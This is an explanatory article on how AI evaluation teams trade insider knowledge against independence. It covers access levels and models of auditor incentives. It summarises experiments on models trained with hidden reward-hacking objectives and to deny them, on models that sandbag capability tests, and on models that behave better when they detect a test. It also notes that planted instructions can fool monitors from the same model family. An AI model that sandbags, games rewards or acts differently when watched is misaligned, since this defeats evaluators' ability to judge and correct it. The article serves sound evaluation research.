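# Insider Knowledge and Independence in AI Evaluation Teams

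## What evaluation teams do, and the two qualities wanted of them

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, whether they behave as their makers intend, and whether their safeguards work. AI companies evaluate their own models before and after release, and so do government institutes, nonprofit groups, contractors and academics, often on terms that the companies set. The people who built a system know it best but also lose most from a bad result, while people with nothing to lose tend to see far less of the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements about its own safety draw on inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, while outsiders may be disinterested but still see too little to judge the risk.

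Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" only for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They define an "audit" as a systematic examination by a qualified party, ending in a stated degree of assurance.

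Much of the daily work is testing for dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* ("frontier" meaning the most capable systems of the day). The quickest method is an automated evaluation, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as a repeatable test that scores each item without direct human judgement. A second language model often does the marking. In agent tests, the evaluators give a model software tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts in fields such as biology or hacking try to get something harmful out of the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people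 who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. The institute arranges these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, manual ones a week or two, and full expert red teaming several weeks. A worrying result in a quicker tier triggers testing in a slower one.

Whether a model behaves as intended is harder to test, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes work by the nonprofit lab Transluce, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but company staff who test their own product under their own names may see more cautious answers than other users would.

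Several decisions depend on the results. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a company's internal team usually assesses what the model can do and then whether the protections are adequate, and that outsiders may confirm either stage. The company then decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Governments use results to prepare for new risks, and customers, investors and insurers would like to use them to decide whom to trust. None of them should treat a clean result as certifying that a system is safe, because the AI Security Institute considers the science too young to support that claim with confidence.

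### Insider knowledge and the forms of access

Companies and their critics agree, at least in their published statements, on what a good evaluator needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence first, and aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. The term insider knowledge concerns this gap. It means what an evaluator knows about a system beyond what a user can see, and it has three parts: access (permission to look), expertise (skill) and context (knowing how the company built the system and how people use it).

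An evaluator can easily have one of these parts without the others. A specialist in breaking safeguards may have only a customer's account, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of ordinary users. An engineer who left the company last month has plenty of context but no access. Access alone does little, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Chiodo also wants the audit team to have expertise matching every role on the development team, since auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand.

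Access has grades of its own. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect its internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values that pass through the network as it handles an input). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took these terms from software testing and filled in the steps between, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, refined them:

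- Black-box access at its barest is the public product with its filters on. A better version comes before release and lets the evaluator switch the filters off, query a copy of the model that the company has not trained to refuse, or read the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside. With the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word, for example, an evaluator can estimate how often a behaviour would occur without relying on repeated sampling alone.
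- "De facto" white-box access lets the evaluator run any procedure on the model through the company's systems, but not copy the weights.
- Full white-box access removes that last limit.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Fine-tuning is further training on data the evaluator chooses, and it can bring out abilities that a model does not normally display. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it a step higher, at de facto white-box. The phrase "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the evaluators list what they could do.

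Casper and colleagues add a category separate from these levels, "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. This written context helps an evaluator decide where to look, which matters because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access, which is sensible because access that expires in a week rules out most of the slower methods.

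Black-box testing is still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks forms of access by how close they would bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, but it argues for black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the actual system under audit. An evaluator who has every document but cannot query the model can study only a description of it.

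### Independence

Evaluators are independent when they have no reason to favour a particular result. Financial independence means that their income does not depend on the finding, and organisational independence means that nobody with an interest in the finding can give them orders. Editorial independence means that they control what they publish. Social independence means that they have no friendships or loyalties that would make bad news awkward to deliver.

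The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, puts much of this into terms that could go in a contract. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, subject only to a time-limited process for removing sensitive material. It should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and its funding should continue even if its report is unflattering. The letter covers social ties only through a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, perhaps because a contract cannot prevent friendships.

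A company's internal auditor may have some organisational independence, because they answer to the board rather than to the head of the product, but still hold shares that would lose value after a bad report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has more financial independence than editorial independence. It is funded by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts model access and usage credits from the companies themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to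 employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. The disclosure by itself shows only that some staff have a reason to go easy on a company, not that they did.

An evaluator can also have insider knowledge or independence but not both. A well-paid contractor may have full access to a model but depend on the same client to renew the contract next year. A university researcher with a secure job can publish anything but has access only to the public product.

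### The main kinds of team

The scores below are rough judgements of the typical case in late 2026. "High" always means more insider knowledge or more independence.

| Team | Access | Expertise | Context | Financial independence | Organisational independence | Editorial independence | Social independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | High | High | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
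| Company staff outside the product line | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Paid contractor | Varies with contract | High in its speciality | Low to medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Low to medium | High | Low to medium | High if donors pay | High | Medium | Varies |
| Government institute | Medium | Varies by country | Low to medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
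| Embedded evaluator | High | High | Medium, rising with time | Depends on funder | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bounty hunter | Low | Varies | Low | Paid to find flaws | High | Varies | High |

Government institutes vary widely. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten network members, from Kenya and Singapore to the United States and the European Union. State evaluators can use national-security information in their tests, which few private groups can do. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow the technology, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision.

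The embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to that of its staff, is meant to score high on both sides of the table. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement looks weakest in the social column. Chiodo described to Krywko how auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. Chiodo and Edwards were making predictions and had not seen capture happen at Anthropic.

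Bounty hunters do not fit well in the financial column. The company pays them for each flaw they report, which gives them a reason to find problems and perhaps to exaggerate them.

### From testing models to assessing companies

Outside testing began with short examinations of single models. When OpenAI let outside testers try GPT-4 before its release in 2023, they could not fine-tune it and never had access to the version the company later deployed. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading systems had still involved little beyond black-box queries. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to the AI Security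 Institute's timings, a week is enough for automated tests and some manual work, but not for full expert red teaming. At the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues still described outside assessments as one-off snapshots, with comparatively little attention to how the company managed risk.

Testing only the finished model may miss much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. METR had begun to look beyond the finished model in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) then announced periodic assessments, in partnership with AI companies, of the risk that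 people lose control of AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities that no test of a finished model would have revealed. By autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to embed evaluators, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

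### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can help determine how much each quality is worth by showing when a knowledgeable team beats an independent one, but they need numbers as inputs, and controlled experiments supply only a few. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how much access improves the odds of finding the flaw, at least for the kinds of flaws that people plant. Other experiments give experts the same evidence and vary only their stake in the conclusion. This isolates the effect of the stake, but in a setting much simpler than a real job.

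Field studies of inspectors and auditors in other industries follow people with real fees and careers at risk, but they apply to AI only by analogy. Accident inquiries can trace how a warning got lost inside an organisation, but because they start from disasters, they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked. The contracts and reports of outside evaluators at AI companies are the most direct evidence, but they are also the newest, and parts of them are redacted. They are most useful when a company and an outsider judged the same material and published both verdicts. Bug bounties show what many outsiders can find with little access. Insider-threat research covers the risks of giving them more, since anyone with authorised access can also leak, steal or sabotage.

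## A simple model of knowledge and independence

Investors who rely on a company's accounts cannot watch the audit, so they have to guess how good it was. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's judgement, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in their field. If we put "flaw in an AI system" in place of "breach", and the true chances in place of the market's estimate, we get a formula for evaluation teams:

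quality = detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the chance that an evaluator finds a flaw that exists. The reporting rate is the chance that an evaluator who has found a flaw reports it in full. Insider knowledge mostly raises the detection rate, and independence mostly raises the reporting rate.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of team, using invented numbers.

| Team | Detection rate | Reporting rate | Quality |
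|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Outsider with little access | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Embedded evaluator | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The internal team and the outsider have nearly equal overall scores, for opposite reasons, and a small change to the inputs would reverse their order. The embedded evaluator has a higher overall score than both, although it does not have the best score in either column.

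Because the rates multiply, a given improvement raises quality most when it is made to the lower rate. Raising the outsider's detection rate by 0.1 would lift their quality from 0.38 to about 0.48, while perfect honesty would lift it only to 0.40. For the internal team, protecting people who report bad news would help more than better tools. The embedded evaluator could be partly captured and still do better than the internal team, as long as their reporting rate fell from 0.80 to no lower than about 0.57.

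### Two teams and their shared blind spots

Suppose a company keeps its internal team and also lets in the outsider. A team misses a flaw if it fails to find it or fails to report it, and we assume that a miss by one team doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The probability that both teams miss a flaw is then 0.60 × 0.62, or about 0.37. Together they report about 0.63 of all flaws, more than the embedded evaluator does alone.

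That figure is optimistic, because two teams often miss the same things. Suppose that a quarter of flaws are invisible to both teams, while each team keeps its overall rate. The internal team must then catch 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%, of the visible flaws, and the outsider 51%. Together they catch about 77% of the visible flaws, or 58% of all flaws, which is barely better than one embedded evaluator would do. The pair would also reach 58% with an outsider who scored just 0.30 but whose misses were independent of the internal team's. So a company adding a second team should consider how differently that team works as well as how good it is.

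*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats the same problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems, representing the overlap as a correlation between the auditor's misses and those of the audited system. In the example above, a correlation of about 0.21 is enough to cause the damage. According to the paper, two systems built on the same underlying model are likely to share blind spots. For instance, a planted instruction that hijacks an AI agent also tends to fool a monitor from the same model family. This matters for human teams too, because they often use a language model to mark their tests. If an internal team and an outsider use the same model for marking, they will share its errors even if their finances are separate.

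Human teams can also fail together in other ways. An outsider who plans their tests from the company's documents will miss whatever the documents leave out. If the company can redact both teams' reports, the public may not hear of a flaw even when both teams find it.

### False alarms

With the formula so far, an evaluator who reports everything as a flaw would score a perfect 1 despite being useless. We therefore also need to count false alarms, which context makes much easier to avoid. For example, an evaluator who knows that a separate filter blocks a dangerous answer in the deployed product will not report that answer as if customers could obtain it.

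Suppose there are 110 suspicious behaviours, of which 10 are real flaws (these numbers are also invented). The outsider recognises 4 of the real flaws and wrongly flags 20 of the 100 harmless behaviours, so only one in six of their flags is right. The embedded evaluator recognises 7 real flaws and wrongly flags 5 harmless behaviours, so more than half of their flags are right. After investigating 20 false alarms, company engineers may stop reading the outsider's reports, including the 4 that describe real flaws.

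Context can also sometimes lead a person to dismiss a real flaw, because someone who knows the reason for every odd behaviour can usually think of a reason to dismiss one.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

In another 1981 paper, DeAngelo explained why a capable auditor might keep quiet. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An audit costs less to perform once the auditor has learned how the client's business runs. Competing auditors therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the loss from later fees. This gives the client bargaining power, because the auditor would lose those later fees if the client carried out a threat to change auditors.

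AI evaluators can be in a similar position even when they charge nothing. Context about one company takes months to acquire and is much less useful elsewhere. The evaluator who has learned the most about a company therefore loses the most if the company cuts off their access, so insider knowledge can itself reduce independence.

We can write this as a condition. Let V be the value to the evaluator of publishing an unwelcome finding, A the worth of continuing access, and p the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. The evaluator publishes only if

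V > p × A

With V at 3 and A at 10, the evaluator publishes when p is 0.2, because the expected loss is 2, and holds back when p is 0.4, because the expected loss is 4. Even a conscientious evaluator might keep quiet about a small flaw in order to be there to find a large one, since A includes the value of all the flaws the evaluator hopes to find next year. The same reasoning applies to each paragraph of a report, so one would expect softened wording more often than silence. We would need evidence beyond this condition to know how often AI evaluators actually soften their reports.

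Funding mainly changes A, which includes the fee if the company pays. If donors pay instead, A no longer includes the fee, though the evaluator still values the access. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and industry-wide levies. An insurer might also raise V, since it loses money when an evaluator plays down a risk and would presumably reward accuracy. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, and they do not recommend any of them in particular.

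Guaranteed terms lower p. A contract that grants two years of access whatever the evaluator finds brings p close to zero at first, but p rises as the renewal date approaches. *Who Audits Whom* gives its highest grade for independence to auditors who can enforce a right of access and are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited party. According to the same paper, most outside audits of algorithms fall short of this because the audited organisation pays for them.

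Rival evaluators can make the condition easier or harder to meet. A company that can choose among several evaluators can easily drop an awkward one, which raises p. But if a rival has access to the same system and publishes the flaw first, the evaluator who kept quiet looks incompetent or dishonest, which raises the value of publishing. I suspect rivals do harm when the company picks one evaluator at a time and help when several test the same system at once.

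DeAngelo expected an auditor's other clients to help keep it independent. An auditor publicly caught covering up for one client may lose the rest, so their fees act as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and large firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were sceptical because nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client in the way the argument requires, and because they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. The bond may be weaker still for AI evaluators, who have only a few frontier companies to work with. If all of those companies prefer discreet evaluators, an evaluator that writes a blunt report about one could lose access to several.

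### Side deals between evaluator and company

The condition above treats A as fixed, but a company with a lot to hide could raise it, by offering wider access, a larger contract or a job. The economist Jean Tirole analysed deals of this kind in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). Tirole's model has an owner, a worker, and a supervisor whom the owner employs to learn about the worker. Sometimes the supervisor obtains hard evidence, which they can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will pay the supervisor anything up to that amount to hide it. To prevent the deal, the owner has to offer the supervisor at least as much for reporting:

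R ≥ G

Here R is the reward for reporting, and G is what the supervised party gains from concealment.

In AI evaluation, the owner is the public or a regulator, the worker is the company, and the supervisor is the evaluator. But G can be too large for a reward to match. If a delayed launch would cost a company $50 million, nobody is going to pay an evaluator $50 million for each flaw. Large rewards would also tempt evaluators to exaggerate, which Tirole's supervisor cannot do. Large rewards are safest for flaws that someone else can reproduce.

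There are two cheaper remedies. One is to make side deals harder. In later versions of the theory, part of a bribe's value is lost before it reaches the supervisor, so a smaller reward is enough to keep the supervisor honest. A ban on evaluators taking jobs or other business from a company they have just evaluated works this way. The other remedy is to make less depend on the evaluator's report. If a regulator requires the same safeguards for every model above a certain size, a company gains less by hiding a bad test result. The drawback is that the regulator then makes less use of what the evaluator knows.

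Tirole's argument also gives readers a reason to be more suspicious of a clean report than of a damning one when the evaluator depends on the company. The company may pay someone to hide bad news about its model, but it has no reason to pay anyone to hide good news.

### When two partisans beat one neutral investigator

All of this assumes that we want evaluators to be neutral. In court, a prosecutor argues one side and a defence lawyer the other, and nobody expects either to be impartial. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) sets out conditions under which such a system beats a single neutral investigator. In its model, a decision maker must choose between option A, option B and the status quo, and needs someone to look for evidence for A and for B. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the difficulty with using one investigator for both. The investigator's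 reward has to depend on the decision, because a decision is easier to verify than the information behind it. But if the investigator finds evidence for both options, the findings cancel out and the decision maker stays with the status quo, just as if the investigator had found nothing.

Let x be the chance that a search on one side finds something, K the cost of the search, and w the reward for moving the decision in either direction. By searching both sides rather than one, a single investigator changes their expected gain by

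x(1 − 2x)w − K

When x is a half or more, this is negative however large the reward. For example, if x is 0.6, one search moves the decision 60% of the time, while two searches move it only 48% of the time, because they often find evidence on both sides. The investigator would rather not do the second search even if it took no effort. With two partisans, the decision maker can reward each one only when their side prevails, which gives both a reason to search.

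The partisans' advantage depends on this crude form of payment. A decision maker who could pay directly for each piece of evidence would do just as well with one investigator. The simple version also ignores that a partisan may find evidence for the other side and hide it. This seems a serious worry for AI companies, since an internal team that argues for releasing a model is also the team most likely to find evidence against releasing it. An outside critic with an ordinary customer's account cannot make up for what that team hides, so a company that wants to use partisans has to give the critics good access too.

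Beniers and colleagues add that the order of work matters. When two partisans search at the same time and one finds something early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and so stops looking unless the decision maker also rewards that outcome. When they search in turn, the decision maker can set the second one's reward based on what the first one found. The decision maker then pays less in rewards, but the decision takes longer or rests on less information. In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the company similarly stated its case first, although METR's job was to review the case rather than oppose it.

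Adding a second investigator can leave the decision maker worse off. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) compares one expert who gathers two pieces of information about a project with two experts who gather one each. If nobody colludes, two experts are better, because the decision maker can reward each of them only when the other's report and the project's outcome both support what they reported. But this contract gives the experts a reason to agree on their reports in advance. It also gives the decision maker a reason to bribe one expert to contradict the other, to avoid paying the second expert's reward. When both kinds of collusion are possible, a single expert is better. Gromb and Martimort conclude that without public and transparent reporting, relying on several experts may be counterproductive. For AI companies, this is an argument for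 letting outsiders publish, and for having internal and external teams record their findings before they see each other's.

### Where the model is too simple

Nobody can measure either rate directly in a working company, because the detection rate depends on how many flaws nobody found and the reporting rate on how many people found but did not report. Financial auditing still has the same problem after decades of research. Rajgopal and colleagues, for example, used allegations against auditors from the American securities regulator's enforcement actions and investors' lawsuits, which include only failures that came to light.

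The formula also gives every flaw equal weight. But the reporting rate may be lowest for the most serious flaws, since a company gains most by concealing those. A team that reports 80% of the flaws it finds could still be withholding the most serious ones.

Finally, the two rates affect each other. Evaluators who know they will not report a certain kind of flaw have little reason to look for it, so a low reporting rate can lower the detection rate. A stake in the result may also bias evaluators' judgement, so that they see a flaw and sincerely decide it is harmless. It is then hard to say whether detection or reporting has failed.

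Trust works in the opposite direction, because staff may tell a trusted insider about problems they would not mention to someone likely to publish them. Suppose the embedded evaluator becomes stricter and their reporting rate rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but staff become guarded and the detection rate falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Quality drops from 0.56 to 0.52, even though the evaluator is more independent.

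## Experiments on how much access helps evaluators

The simple model above used invented detection rates. Auditing games, in which teams search for a planted flaw, can replace some of them with measurements. Charnock and colleagues predict that deeper access will reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. So far, the games best support this prediction for access that lets teams search the training data or train the model further. The results for inspecting a model's activations are much more mixed.

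### Four human teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that later experiments followed. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the system that scores a model during training instead of doing the task well. They did this by training it on documents that described the flaw, then trained it not to admit to having it. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, says the model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Teams of auditors had to find the one motive behind these habits, and three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

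Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even with equal access, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams' access also differed, and the team that failed lacked several kinds, so its failure does not show which kind it needed. Teams also differ in skill, and nobody can rerun the game with people who already know the answer.

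Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how the company got round this by giving the job to AI agents, which it could restart as often as it liked. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. The keys to success were interpretability tools, which help an auditor understand what is happening inside a model, and a search through the training data. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to that data. An evaluator with the weights but no training data would probably have gained much less from the tools.

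In 2026 Anthropic repeated the game with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the win rate at 12–15%, four to five times the baselines, but the auditors still failed more than five times in six.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that hides what it can do, or "sandbags", could pass a test for dangerous capabilities that it ought to fail. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could catch this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three honest ones, some with harmless quirks. A blue team of similar size had to tell them apart. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging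 model and no more than 50% to each honest one, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

| Model | What it really did | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, phase one | After training access |
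|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team therefore classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got two or three right by tossing a coin. After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

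The black-box methods did worst. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, while the honest models' quirks looked like signs of sandbagging. Prompting was no better, because some prompts improved the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

The main white-box method was a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of deception. Probe scores were clearly raised across many tests on Cedar, which was in fact sandbagging. But the probes also gave false alarms on Baobab and did not work on Oak. The team could not tell whether the probes had detected deception or something else, so it had no good grounds for trusting the results. It gave them little weight and missed Cedar, the one sandbagger the probes had caught.

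Training worked much better. After the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its performance rose sharply on many tests, which convinced the team that Cedar had been holding back. The same method would have exposed Oak, raising its performance by about 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged, but the team ran out of time before trying it. As a result, the team ended up wrong about Oak after judging it correctly in phase one. Apparently, a team with deeper access but too little time to use it can do worse on a particular model than it did before.

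Training also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 points in one case, so a rise does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because they can train the model and take the higher score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* rates training as a better way to remove underperformance than to detect it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds some support from work on other kinds of flaw. Restricted training on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them, though the method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing.

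These games are too small to establish detection rates, since they involved only ten models, counting an earlier trial game, and one blue team. The trial also shows that detection depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find. Its models were simpler, and in 40 person-hours the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused none of the honest models.

### Larger tests with AI auditors

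For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets, made up of 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

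| Extra tool | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, agent writes the inputs | Black-box | About 35% |
| Continuing raw text, a second model writes many inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
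| Pushing activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some targets. On the models that were easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features raised that to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

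A tool can make an investigator agent less effective by wasting its time. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads instead of asking more useful questions.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that the best black-box methods beat the white-box ones. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. In two of three settings, an AI auditor recovered the secret more than 90% of the time by writing the beginning of the model's reply or making the model write the user's side of the conversation. White-box tools also generally beat simple questioning, but by a smaller margin.

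The most successful black-box methods still needed more access than an ordinary customer's account provides. They needed control over the exact text fed to the model, including parts that a chat product fills in itself. A company can grant that control without revealing anything about the model's internals, so it may be the easiest useful improvement in access for an outsider who now has only the public product.

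*Pando* (2026) compared white-box methods, which look inside the model, with black-box methods on the same budget. It varied whether the model explained its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, some white-box methods helped, particularly one that traces which parts of the input influenced the answer, but most of the others failed.

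All these figures depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good, and the advantage shrank once the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations. Flaws that arise by accident during long training may be more diffuse and even harder to find. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The investigating agent in *AuditBench* was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of white-box tools.

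### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that is willing to deceive people and can tell when it is being tested may behave well until release. Evaluators can sometimes see in its chain of thought that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without writing this down. They could then detect this only by examining the model's internal state.

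The best evidence in the article comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the remarks directly, this is good evidence that suspicion of a test affected the behaviour. An evaluator who only watched the model would have underestimated its rate of misbehaviour by almost half. The researchers needed more than ordinary black-box access because they had to edit the model's reasoning, but they did not need to see its weights or activations.

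Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's work for evidence of test awareness that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's tools found unspoken signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken signs. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders and found signs of test awareness in 16% of cases in which the model had said nothing about a test.

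The autoencoder figure may be less reliable than it looks, because "the model suspects a test" is a single claim, and autoencoder explanations may be unreliable at that level of detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such explanations could distinguish a true account of a model's activations from a false one. They matched the right account to the conversation in all 320 comparisons with accounts from other conversations. But when the rival account was false in just one claim, they matched the true one only 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference was about one and a half standard errors.

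Apollo Research also argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it suppresses what a model says. The *AuditBench* results weigh somewhat against this, since white-box tools helped least on the models trained most strongly against confessing. However, *AuditBench* covered finding hidden behaviours in general and did not measure how much models behaved better because they recognised a test, so it cannot refute the argument. *Pando* supports a limited version of the argument, because we cannot trust a model's own account if it adjusts its behaviour for a test.

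The organisation stands to benefit, as its business is testing models for deception and it would be among the first to receive the access it recommends. That access includes raw chains of thought, permission to fine-tune, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants outsiders to have whatever access the company's internal team used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. This last request seems reasonable even if white-box tools find few extra flaws. If a company says its model behaves well when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, an outsider who cannot do the same cannot check the claim. Companies and regulators have begun to write levels of access into contracts and codes, but the experiments do not yet show that evaluators find more flaws with each higher level.

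### An assessment without a reliable number

More access to a model does not help much when the test no longer works. In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and answers to questions about its safety claims. By the definitions used here, this is still black-box access, though generous, with some company documentation.

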